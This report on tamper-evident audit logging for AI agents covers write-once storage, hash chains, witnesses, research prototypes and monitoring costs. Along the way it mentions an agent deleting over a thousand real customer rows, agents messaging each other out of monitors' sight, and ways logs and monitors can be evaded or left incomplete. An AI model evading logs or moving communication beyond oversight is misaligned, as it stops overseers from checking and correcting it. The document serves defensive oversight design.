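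In compliance mode, no user can delete a locked version, shorten its retention period or switch it to governance mode. This includes the root user, who normally has complete control of the account. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends compliance mode for agent audit trails.

Compliance mode also prevents the shop from shortening a retention period, so if it types ten years instead of one, it must store those entries for ten years. An individual lock setting overrides the bucket's default, so a recorder with permission to set retention periods could lock its entries for only one day. The shop can prevent both errors with a bucket policy that sets a minimum and maximum period. It should also withhold permission to set periods from the recorder, which can rely on the default.

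A legal hold keeps a version locked with no end date. It is independent of the retention period, so it can protect a record whose retention period ends during an investigation. The SEC wanted something similar in 2003 because a broker might receive a subpoena for records it was about to delete. But any user with the right permission can remove a legal hold, and if the retention period has passed, removing the hold leaves the record unlocked.

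S3 also offers variable retention for when nobody knows the end date at the start. The operator turns on an event hold with a duration, say one year. The record stays locked while the hold is on and for a year after someone releases it. This would suit an agent that works on one task for months, since the operator could release the hold when the task ends.

AWS says that Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, has assessed Object Lock against Rule 17a-4, and that the finding applies to the service "when properly configured". A bucket can have Object Lock switched on and still have very little protection against the engineering team, for example if it is in governance mode and half the team can bypass the lock.

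### Who may do what

The lock protects entries already in the bucket. Permissions control who can add entries, read them and change the bucket's settings, so an operator should divide those powers.

| Role | Access to the log | Harm possible if an attacker takes over the role |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | None, and no credentials for any other role | None through this role |
| Recorder | May add entries | False entries, or no new entries |
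| Investigator | May read every version | A leak of the contents |
| Legal officer | May place and remove legal holds | Early loss of records whose retention has expired |
| Storage administrator | May change settings and permissions | Weaker protection for future entries |

This division fails if an agent uses the credentials of someone listed in the table. The shop's agent uses the developer's credentials, so the division would fail there if the developer also administered the log. To prevent this, an operator could keep the log in a separate cloud account and give no role in it to anyone whose credentials an agent uses.

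Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) similarly argues that an agent needs broad authority to do useful work, and that this authority often covers backups in the same account under the same roles. Snowflake sells write-once backups that, it says, even the account administrator can't delete. The post is marketing and reports no test, but the reasoning is sound.

Software that just has no delete function gives records weaker protection than write-once storage. Vendure, which makes software for online shops, offers an audit log that its program can only add entries to. The company acknowledges in its documentation that anyone with direct access to the database could still change or remove entries.

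The SEC decided in 1997 that brokers don't have to log who reads their records, because reading a record can't alter it. The rule should be stricter for a log of agents' actions, because the log may contain secrets.

### What the lock can't protect

Write-once storage prevents changes to false entries as well as true ones. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers' systems to automatically check the "completeness and accuracy" of their storage processes. That check can confirm that all the records a broker submitted arrived intact, but it can't detect records the broker never submitted.

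Even a live copy can disappear before it reaches storage, because a recorder usually holds entries in memory for a moment while it sends them. The SEC dealt with a slower version of this problem in 1997, when brokers wanted to fill an optical disk before duplicating it. The SEC allowed this if they kept the data on another medium in the meantime. A recorder can likewise keep its own copy until the storage service confirms it has the entry. For the most dangerous actions, an operator could have the harness wait for that confirmation before running the command, but a log outage would then stop the agent.

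The operator also chooses what to store. Brokers only have to keep emails that relate to their "business as such", so somebody has to decide which emails qualify. An operator of agents makes a similar choice when it decides which tools to record.

According to AWS, the only way to delete a locked version early in compliance mode is to close the account. Anyone with the authority to do that, including an intruder who gains it, can therefore destroy the whole log at once. A second copy with a different provider would survive. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to have a backup system or some other form of redundancy, but it doesn't require a different provider.

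Operators often encrypt their logs, and Object Lock then protects the encrypted data. If the operator loses the key, the log will remain for the full retention period, but nobody will be able to read it. The keys therefore need at least as much protection as the log, including a backup that the agent can't reach.

Finally, once the retention period ends, an ordinary user with permission to delete can remove the record. AWS suggests keeping operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years, depending on the law. In the Medicare incident, where notice came after 84 days, a 90-day log would have had six days of protection left, enough time to place a legal hold but not much else.

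### Personal data and passwords

The lock also covers any personal data in the log, such as the deleted customers' email addresses. If one of those customers, a Ms Testa, asks the shop to erase her data, the shop can't do so in compliance mode until the year is up.

European privacy law gives her the right to ask. Privacy World's *From Blocks to Rights* (2025) lists the parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that conflict with unchangeable records. People can have their data corrected or deleted. Companies must also collect no more than they need, keep it no longer than they need it, and build these protections into their systems from the start. The GDPR makes an exception for data that EU or national law requires a company to keep, but that exception doesn't cover an operator that logs its agents by choice.

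A blockchain is a shared ledger that participants can add to but can't easily edit. The European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines on blockchains in April 2025 (EDPB, 2025). heise online's *Right to erasure* reports that the board advised against storing personal data in a blockchain where this conflicts with data-protection principles.

Write-once storage conflicts less with the right to erasure than a blockchain does, because its locks expire and one operator is clearly responsible for it. Regulators seem to value clear responsibility. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) defended its preference for permissioned blockchains, which only approved parties can join, by saying that they make it easier to allocate responsibilities. But a customer's right to erasure can apply before the locks expire, so the conflict remains.

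Passwords are a more urgent problem, but in one respect an easier one. An agent may put a password in a command or repeat it in its reasoning, and AWS lists credentials in reasoning traces among the common mistakes in agent logging. If a password gets into a locked log, the operator can make the logged copy useless by changing the password, but can't do the same for a name such as Ms Testa's.

Operators have several ways to limit what they lock away, and each makes an investigator's job harder.

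**Redaction before writing.** A filter removes personal data and passwords before the entry reaches storage. AWS calls this the only reliable place to do it. A password that the filter misses stays in the log until the lock expires, and a detail that it wrongly removes can't be recovered. Some of those details are needed later. For example, OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records partly through stolen credentials, which they couldn't have done if both logs had been fully redacted.

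**Fingerprints.** The log stores a fingerprint of the sensitive value, and the operator keeps the original in storage that can be erased. The same value always gives the same plain fingerprint, so two companies could find a shared credential without showing it to each other. An investigator can also check a guess against the fingerprint, but can't read the value once the original is erased.

Anyone can fingerprint a guessed value and look for a match. Guessing a long random credential is hopeless, but somebody with a list of likely email addresses can test each one. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the EU guidelines therefore describe fingerprints made with a random addition (a salt) or a secret key. These are much harder to guess from outside, but two companies using different keys would get different fingerprints for the same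 credential and miss the match. 2B Advice's *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025) reports the board's warning that hashed or encrypted data can still be personal data, so fingerprinting doesn't necessarily take the data outside the law.

The operator encrypts each customer's details with a separate key and destroys that key when the customer asks for erasure. The locked entry stays in place, but nobody can read the encrypted part. PPC Land notes that this protection lasts only until someone breaks the encryption, which is a serious worry for a permanent blockchain but less so for a log that the shop deletes after a year.

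Anyone who can destroy the encryption keys can make evidence unreadable, which is very close to the power that write-once storage was meant to remove. An employee who wanted to hide what happened to the 1,164 real customers could destroy the keys without touching the log. To guard against this, the shop would need to have two people approve each destruction, keep a locked record of it, and apply any legal hold to the keys as well as the entries.

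In **governance mode**, the operator can allow a few people to delete locked entries. Cohasset Associates notes in its report on the storage software MinIO that this flexibility may help with privacy requirements. But a person who can delete Ms Testa's address can also delete the rest of the entry.

The shop would probably do best to redact passwords but keep their fingerprints, encrypt each customer's details under a separate key, and leave everything else readable. If Ms Testa's key were later destroyed, an investigator could still read the delete command, the time, the agent's identity and the count of 1,204. The investigator could not tell that she was one of the customers, which is what she asked for.

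### 1.3 terabytes a day

Log volume matters much more to a large operator than to the shop. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take about 259 million actions a day. At 5 kilobytes an action, the log would grow by about 1.3 terabytes a day.

The rate of one action every ten seconds and the size of 5 kilobytes are assumptions, and the size could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A short command and its reply take up much less than 5 kilobytes, while a long web page or several pages of reasoning take up more. At an average of 50 kilobytes, the log would grow by 13 terabytes a day. Compression would reduce the storage needed, while keeping a second copy would double it.

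Under the original assumptions, the amount stored depends on how long the operator keeps each entry. The periods below are the upper ends of the ranges AWS suggests for different kinds of log.

| Retention period | Kind of log | Data in storage once the oldest entries start to expire |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Debugging | 18 terabytes |
| 90 days | Operations | 117 terabytes |
| 7 years | Compliance | 3,300 terabytes |

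Even the largest figure is affordable for a company that runs 30,000 agents. At an assumed price of $20 a terabyte per month, storing seven years of records would cost about $66,000 a month. But a person who checked one action every second for eight hours would read only 28,800, so reading a single day's log would take 9,000 people.

AWS recommends sorting logs into streams with different retention periods to save money. This is reasonable for debugging output but risky for agents' actions, for the same reason that recording only some actions is risky. Shortening the retention period for all actions would be a safer way to save money, as long as the period stays much longer than incidents take to be discovered.

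The volume also affects how the recorder writes. Saving each action as a separate object would create 259 million objects a day, so a large operator would probably group them. A file covering one minute would hold 180,000 actions and take up about 900 megabytes. If the recorder kept those actions only in memory and crashed before writing the file, they would all be lost. The lock would also apply to the whole file, so even in governance mode, nobody could delete one customer's details without deleting the other actions in the file. Files covering less time would reduce both problems, but there would be more of them to store and search.

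## How can an outsider tell that a record was changed or left out?

The shop's own staff can see that the deletion entry is locked in Amazon's storage. A customer, insurer or regulator usually gets an exported copy, which looks the same whether or not the original was locked, so they have to trust the shop, the storage company and whoever configured the lock. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) wanted to replace much of that trust with proof. In their slides, they object that the security of write-only appliances depends on the appliances working correctly. They designed a log whose keeper has to prove, on demand, that the old entries are still there and unchanged.

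An outsider can't reliably tell by reading the log closely. For *Hearsay* (2026), researchers gave records of agents' runs to AI models from three vendors and to a panel of people. Readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten. But when the researchers altered a record, even the best reader noticed only half of the changes, and the two readers best at naming faults couldn't tell what the harness had left out.

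### Four records in a chain

The fingerprints in earlier examples come from a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character gives a completely different output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

A hash chain applies the function to each record joined to the fingerprint before it:

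h(i) = H(h(i−1) || m(i))

Here H is the hash function, m(i) is record number i, h(i) is its fingerprint, and the two bars join two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a value h(0) that everyone knows, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the shop's log has four records, and someone changes the 1,204 in record 2 to 40 without touching anything else. An auditor then recomputes the chain from the start. The fingerprints below are invented and cut to four characters.

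| Record | Content | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's instruction | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | The delete command, with the number of rows deleted | b390 | 52fa |
| 3 | The reply "success" | e84d | 19c7 |
| 4 | The agent's summary | 06ab | d3f5 |

Nobody altered records 3 and 4, but they fail too because their fingerprints depend on record 2's. The auditor therefore looks first at the earliest mismatch.

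The auditor has to hash exactly the same bytes as the recorder. If their programs write the same record with its fields in a different order, for instance, the hashes won't match and the auditor will get a false alarm. Systems that chain records therefore specify one standard way to write each record before hashing it.

The formula contains no secret, so the person who edited record 2 can also replace the last three fingerprints with 52fa, 19c7 and d3f5. The chain is then consistent again, and an auditor who sees only this version has nothing to compare it with. Rebuilding a chain of 10,000 records would take about half a second at the speed of the prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder*, which records and chains an event in about 48 microseconds.

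Cutting off the end is easier still. If someone deletes records 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain.

Digital signatures don't reveal a change made by the operator, because the operator can sign the new version with the same key. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging standard submitted to the IETF, proposes linking records with SHA-256 and makes signatures optional. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a rival draft, lists four proposals with linked records and acknowledges that neither chaining nor signing records is new. An outsider should ask a vendor offering any of these formats who else holds a copy of the latest fingerprint.

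### Erasing old keys

A break-in by an outsider is easier to deal with than a dishonest operator. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, the property that someone who takes over a recorder can't secretly rewrite what it logged before the takeover.

The recorder gets this property by attaching a tag to each record, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. The auditor and the recorder start with the same key, K(1). The recorder uses it to tag record 1, computes the next key as K(2) = H(K(1)), and erases K(1). It repeats these steps for every record.

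An intruder who arrives after record 2 finds only K(3). That key is enough to forge record 3 and all later records, but altering record 2 would require K(2), which the intruder could get only by running the hash function backwards. The auditor kept K(1) on another machine, so she can compute every key and check every tag.

An intruder might still cut off the end of the log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack on KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores its tags unencrypted beside the records. The intruder deletes the recent records and puts back an old tag as the latest. The paper's system, Nitro, keeps one running tag that covers all the records so far and occasionally saves an encrypted copy of it. The intruder can't decrypt the old copies to reuse them. The copies also help an auditor narrow down where the tampering began, which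 is impossible with a single tag for a whole batch.

The timing of the tags matters as much as the keys. If a recorder queues events and tags them later, an intruder who gains control quickly enough can edit them before they are tagged. Nitro avoids this by tagging each event immediately, inside the operating system's kernel.

Heavy load can also make a logging system lose records, perhaps more often than tampering does. In the developers' tests, which involved no tampering, Nitro lost almost no data, while the other logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of theirs. If a recorder drops an event before tagging it, the remaining tags can all still be valid.

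Forward integrity gives little protection against the operator. Anyone who has K(1) can produce a valid tag for any record, and the operator usually sets up the recorder and may have kept K(1). Crosby and Wallach point out that this kind of protection assumes the log keeper is honest until a break-in, while their own design assumes a log keeper who is dishonest from the start.

### Proving that a log has only grown

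Crosby and Wallach arrange the fingerprints in a tree, a structure that Ralph Merkle invented. In the shop's log, the operator would hash the fingerprints of records 1 and 2 together, do the same for records 3 and 4, and then hash the two results into a single fingerprint called the root. The operator signs and publishes the root, and changing any record would produce a different root.

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the operator sends the auditor record 2, the fingerprint of record 1 and the combined fingerprint of records 3 and 4. The auditor uses these to compute the root of the tree and compares it with the published root. She never sees the other records.

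The proof grows slowly because each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among 1,000,000 takes about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof, while an ordinary hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

A different proof shows that new records were added to a log without changing the earlier ones. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three records, and it now has seven. The operator sends her five fingerprints: one for records 1 and 2 together, one each for records 3 and 4, one for records 5 and 6 together, and one for record 7. She uses the first two to recompute the old root and all five to recompute the new one. If both match the signed roots, the first three records are unchanged. An operator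 who had edited record 2 in the meantime couldn't produce five fingerprints that passed both checks.

The prototype could log 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing. Under the earlier assumption of one action every ten seconds per agent, 30,000 agents produce 3,000 actions a second, which one core could handle only if other hardware did the signing. The tree also lets a log delete old records by an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, though it can't delete them while a write-once lock is in force.

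Web security already relies on such trees. A website's certificate confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site, and Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which anyone can look for wrongly issued certificates. *RFC 9162* specifies version 2.0 of the system, in which a log gives out signed timestamps for certificates. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can later request proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't supply it, that is evidence that the log isn't working properly.

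Agents' logs could issue similar receipts. With a signed receipt for the delete command from the shop's log, the developer would have evidence if the shop later dropped the record. However, the log can issue receipts only for actions that reach it, and the developer has to keep them.

An operator can also keep two logs and show them to different customers. Each log can pass every check because it has its own valid tree. Customers discover the deception only if they compare roots or get them from a common source. Crosby and Wallach note that nobody can detect tampering if the log is never audited.

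### What a witness keeps

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores a checkpoint, which consists of the latest fingerprint and the number of records in the log. The witness never has to see the records' contents.

Suppose the shop sends a witness its record count, 4, and its fingerprint, 06ab, at 15:00. If an employee edits record 2 at 16:00 and rebuilds the chain, the new fingerprint will be d3f5, which doesn't match. If the employee cuts off the last two records instead, the count will fall to 2. But the deletion happened at 14:02, so an employee could have altered the record at 14:30, before the first checkpoint, and the witness would have stored the fingerprint of the false version. Frequent checkpoints shorten the period in which this can happen.

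If the log is a tree, the witness needs to do more than file the numbers. In an agent-record format submitted to the IETF as a draft, the service that stores the log is "NOT a trusted party". The witness checks that each new root is consistent with the last, adds its own signature, and publishes that signature where the service can't remove it.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* is a prototype that uses a public blockchain in place of a witness. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner designed it for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party to hold the fingerprints of their records.

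The recorder intercepts each tool call and logs the action the model proposed, the automatic rules that assessed it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the documents and earlier outputs the agent drew on, the versions of its software, and any other agent that delegated the task. The researchers leave out the chain of thought because reasoning text varies between models, may be private or commercially sensitive, and is sometimes covered by contracts that forbid logging it.

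The full content goes into encrypted storage. A short record containing its fingerprint goes into a hash chain, and each batch of 100 records forms a tree. The recorder combines the root of each tree with the fingerprint from the previous batch and posts the result to the blockchain, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. An auditor can confirm that a record belongs to a batch without reading its content. If she needs the content of three events out of a thousand, the operator can give her keys for just those three.

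The researchers added one layer at a time to measure what each contributed. They attacked an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions by editing, deleting or reordering events, or by presenting a second history that split off from the first (a fork).

| Setup | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
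| Plain log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With trees | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain posting | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The time falls in the second row because the recorder switches to a more compact encoding that is quicker to write. The paper reports that the full system adds 48 microseconds, but plain logging already took 20, so the real increase is about 27. Either figure is tiny compared with the time an agent takes to choose its next action. About one event in a hundred takes about 30 milliseconds, because it completes a batch and the recorder must prepare and sign a posting. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real coding runs and found the same pattern.

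The hash chain missed one position in ten, the last event in the log. This design stores each event's fingerprint in the next event, so no event held the last one's fingerprint.

There were no false alarms, but the chain and the trees would do worse against a real attack than they did in these tests. The edits apparently left the later fingerprints unchanged. An intruder who controlled the machine could also have rebuilt the chain and the trees, and only the posted roots would have been out of reach. The fork test comes closest to that attack, and only the full system passed it. Each percentage is based on only ten attempts.

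At the fees the researchers assumed, posting once for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The cost depends on the number of postings, not the number of events, so a company that posted once a minute on the cheaper network would pay about $3.30 a day whether it ran one agent or 30,000.

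A blockchain can't preserve the log, though, because it holds only the roots. If the operator loses the encrypted content and has no other copy, the posting still proves that a record existed, but nobody can find out what it said. An operator could also delay a posting while it altered the batch, so somebody has to watch for late postings. The researchers think hash chains with write-once storage are enough for a company auditing itself, and that a shared log or a timestamping service may be cheaper for parties who can agree on one. They compared the options in theory but tested only their own.

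### halo-record

Unlike Agent Flight Recorder, which is a research prototype, halo-record is free software that companies can install now. Its author, Brian Kuan, previously worked at Vanta, which helps companies meet security standards. He wants vendors of AI agents to give customers a log they can check instead of a written assurance. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the package had about 5,300 lines of code at the end of August 2026, and Kuan described its early users as mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

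The recorder runs inside the agent's program and adds one line to a hash chain for each tool call, model call, approval or access to data. It logs a fingerprint and a summary of a tool's inputs, not the inputs themselves, and removes passwords and personal data that match known patterns from the summary. In the shop's case, an auditor might therefore see a summary of the delete command without the condition that matched 1,164 real customers.

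The halo-record documentation states that a chain kept by the vendor proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. It also acknowledges that the operator could erase the records of an awkward day and rebuild the chain, or leave some actions out from the start.

That statement is still slightly too strong. When Kuan presented the package on Hacker News, as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, a reader asked why someone who holds the chain can't also edit a record and rebuild it. An operator who can rebuild the chain after deleting a day can also rebuild it after changing a number. A chain that never leaves the vendor protects against accidental damage and careless tampering, but the package's slogan about a log the vendor "cannot edit" is true only when someone else holds a fingerprint.

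halo-record has a command for sending the count and latest fingerprint to a witness, and another that compares the log with what the witness holds. Anyone can run a witness, but one that the vendor runs proves nothing to the vendor's customer. Kuan says that a vendor who stops sending checkpoints gives itself away, because the customer will notice the silence. That works only if the customer knows when to expect a checkpoint and looks for it.

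A practical problem raised in the same Hacker News discussion is that no well-known organisation hosts a witness. Kuan agreed, and wondered whether an audit firm or a standards body might do it. He plans to fund the project by running a witness himself, so he has a financial interest in customers wanting one.

The documentation calls the result of the witness check a "completeness verdict". The check can detect that someone deleted records after a checkpoint, but it can't detect an action that never reached the recorder, so it doesn't establish completeness in the usual sense.

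### Events that nobody recorded

A fingerprint is computed from a record, so an action with no record has no fingerprint to check. As in the earlier example of the unapproved email, a log that omits an action can be identical to the log of a run in which the action never happened. Zhao also proves that an independent witness can't distinguish these two cases, because it would receive the same count and fingerprint in both.

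*Agent Flight Recorder* accepts this by listing completeness as something it doesn't try to provide. Other kinds of evidence can still expose some omissions.

| What is missing | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| A copy lost on its way to storage | A gap in the recorder's sequence numbers |
| Everything after the recorder stopped | A missing heartbeat or checkpoint |
| A record that someone deleted after a checkpoint | The witness's count and fingerprint |
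| A record that someone deleted before the next checkpoint, renumbering the rest | A receipt, or a second source |
| An action by a route the recorder doesn't cover | A second source that covers that route |
| An action that no source recorded | Nothing |

Sequence numbers reveal missing records only if the recorder assigns them when it first detects an action. If an overloaded recorder drops an event before numbering it, the numbers will show no gap. A heartbeat shows that the recorder is running, but not that every tool call still passes through it. An operator can check for missed calls by having an agent perform a few harmless actions at random times and confirming that each one appears in the log.

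Comparing the record with a second source can catch much more, but few agents have one. *Hearsay* examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record. The researchers' test environment kept a second source, a ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. The ledger covers only that connection, so it would not show what a script did after the harness started it.

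The second source may also have gaps. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's log names no approval for an email, and the approval server's log for that hour disappeared when the company moved its storage. Because the approval may have existed, Zhao's rule is to call the email undecidable rather than a violation, name the record that would have settled it, and report the lost log as a separate fault.

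Special hardware might eventually make omissions harder. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the gateway in front of an agent's tools inside a protected part of a processor, which can issue a signed statement of which code it is running. A customer could then check that the operator hadn't modified the gateway or switched off its recorder. The researchers haven't built this, and it wouldn't cover actions that bypassed the gateway.

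Some omissions escape every method in the table. If an agent changes a file on a machine where the recorder is off, and the change affects no other system, no second record exists. Two sources can also lack the same events, or one operator can control both and edit them to agree. Agents may pass messages to each other in places that nobody thought to monitor, as OpenAI's agents did. An action that only reads data may leave no trace in the system it reads from, because many services log reads less carefully than changes.

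Customers who hand their data to a vendor worry most that the vendor will copy it. A critic of halo-record on Hacker News pointed out that a vendor could do the agreed work, deliver a log that passes every check, and separately keep a copy of the data. The copying might not involve the agent, so even a complete record of the agent's actions wouldn't contain it.

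## Can the copy stop harm, or does it only explain it afterwards?

A complete and provably unaltered log of the shop's deletion would not have saved any customer's row, because recording only preserves evidence. A person or program still has to read the log and recognise that something is wrong, and preventing harm requires a control that stops an action before it takes effect.

A live copy can help prevent only the actions that come after the one that raises the alarm. If the shop's agent had gone on to clean up the orders and then the invoices, a program reading the copy could have cut off the agent's database access after the first deletion. To stop the first deletion, the shop would have needed a check in front of the database, such as one that counts the matching rows and requires a person's approval to delete more than 100.

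Intervening doesn't always work either. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents repeatedly set prices in a market with two sellers, where such agents tend to drift above the competitive price. They compared logging the agents' decisions with asking for one revision and with vetoing prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and the revision took DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under every intervention. Operators would therefore have to test a control on the model they use.

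### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, despite having early warnings and a live view of its positions. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. A technician missed the eighth, which still had old code that could no longer tell when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

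The warnings had begun at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't review them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened.

At the opening, senior staff saw positions piling up in one account. Their monitoring tool tracked positions after execution, as a risk desk does with a drop copy. But the tool raised no automatic alarms, and it didn't display the account's limit, so whoever was watching had to know the limit already. Heavy trading delayed its reports and made them inaccurate. It also wasn't linked to the router, so it couldn't stop new orders. The technology team tried to fix the fault while orders were still going out, and at one point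 removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers too.

That account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop tied to the limit could have halted the router almost immediately. Even a stop one minute late would have left positions of about $150 million instead of $6.65 billion. These estimates assume the positions grew steadily and all passed through that account, and the slow monitoring tool might have delayed the stop further.

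The SEC also found that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control is a form of reconciliation, and even a crude version would have worked, because 212 orders went in and millions came out. A second technician could have prevented the event by checking the installation, without any log.

meelod writes that in failures like Knight's, information existed but "did not become control". An agent is harder to control in this way because a limit on a trading position has a clear meaning, while an agent's limit might concern spending, messages to outsiders or access to sensitive data. Stopping an agent also takes more than a switch. Staff need to know where it is running, which credentials it holds and what it has already changed. A drop copy can supply much of that list quickly, which is probably its most useful contribution during an emergency.

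### Acting first or copying first

A recorder can send its copy after an action happens, or a gateway in front of the agent's tools can hold the action until the storage service confirms that it has the copy.

Suppose an agent takes five actions a second and each copy takes two seconds to reach storage. If the recorder crashes, the log may be missing up to ten of the agent's last actions before the crash, which are often the ones an investigator most wants to see.

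Waiting for confirmation closes this gap but slows the agent down. If each confirmation takes 20 milliseconds, 1,000 actions take 20 seconds longer. That's a 10% delay for an agent that acts five times a second. An agent that spends five seconds on each action needs about 83 minutes for 1,000 of them, so few people would notice the delay.

| | Act first, copy afterwards | Copy first, act after confirmation |
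|---|---|---|
| Added time for 1,000 actions | None | 20 seconds |
| Possible loss in a crash | The last ten actions | The result of an action, but not the command |
| Effect of a log outage | The agent keeps working without a record | The agent stops |
| Best suited to | Searches, drafts and changes that are easy to undo | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions |

The outage is the more serious drawback. A storage service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and the agent would be stopped for that whole time. An attacker could also halt a company's agents just by taking down its log. The operator could reduce this risk by sending copies to two storage services and letting the agent continue when either one confirms.

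Turquoise blocks sponsored clients' orders when a broker's drop-copy connection stays down. A similar rule could be a compromise for agents, letting them continue through a short outage but stopping them during a long one. With a limit of one minute, an agent taking five actions a second could take 300 actions before it had to stop. The recorder would need to store copies of those actions safely in the meantime.

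Confirmation can cover only the command, because the result doesn't exist yet, so the recorder has to write a second entry afterwards. In the shop, the first entry would contain the delete command and the second the count of 1,204. If the recorder crashed between the two, an investigator would find a command with no result and know to check the database.

Waiting also doesn't assess the action. The storage service would have confirmed its copy of the shop's delete command, and the gateway would then have let the command through. An operator who wants to block bad actions needs a rule, a monitor or a person to examine each action during the wait.

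*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that rollback may be impossible when an agent's actions are irreversible, and that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. Together these points favour making the agent wait only before actions that are hard to undo. The operator should sort actions by the kind of tool, not by how risky each one looks, since the shop's clean-up looked routine. Sorting by tool doesn't work for a command line, where any script might delete something, so the agent should wait before every command there, which adds very little delay at the speed most agents work.

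### Twelve days of reading

Somebody still has to read the copy. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions from an intrusion that lasted less than five days. At one action a minute, a person would need about 12 days without a break to read them, or more than seven weeks of eight-hour working days.

One action a minute may also be too fast for careful review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents producing intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. When several agents share a task, no single log contains the whole chain of decisions. Piecing together what happened can then be a burden even if every entry is readable, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

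Automated readers can keep up, but they miss some violations and raise false alarms. *Truthgate* (2026) cites an earlier test of two kinds of cheating by coding agents, in which a monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60% of the cases.

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm staff, because violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and ten of those runs contain a violation. A reader that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs would raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 18 hours a day.

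*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) describes a similar problem in an economic model of a regulator and a firm. When people have to review what the AI flags and there are too few reviewers, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the intensity of detection. A partial investment in AI monitoring can then produce a backlog instead of deterring violations.

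A cheap first check can make automated reading less expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a gate that called in a full AI audit only when a trace looked suspicious, using two simulated systems with ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each. The gate cut the amount of text the auditing model processed by 82% in one system and 86% in the other, with the same detection results. But the harmless runs didn't include legitimate sensitive operations, which are the easiest to mistake for attacks, so the savings could be smaller in practice. The researchers also found that a safety-trained model might refuse to assess a trace with harmful content, which is the problem Hugging Face had with commercial models.

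An alarm also needs to reach someone who can act on it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning people oversight only when they have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. There may be nobody like that on duty at three in the morning. An operator could let the monitor pause an agent automatically and leave a person to decide whether to restart it. A false alarm would then usually delay the agent's work by a few hours, which is much better than a real attack setting off an alarm that nobody attends to.

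### When auditing deters

An audit might also prevent harm if the prospect of getting caught changes what an agent does. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to an agent and the penalty for getting caught is 100. If the operator audits 20% of runs and the evidence always survives, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the violation isn't worthwhile. If the evidence survives only 30% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, and the violation is worthwhile.

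The operator could restore deterrence by auditing more than a third of runs, or by raising the penalty above 167. But if the evidence survived only 5% of the time, even auditing every run would give an expected penalty of just 5.

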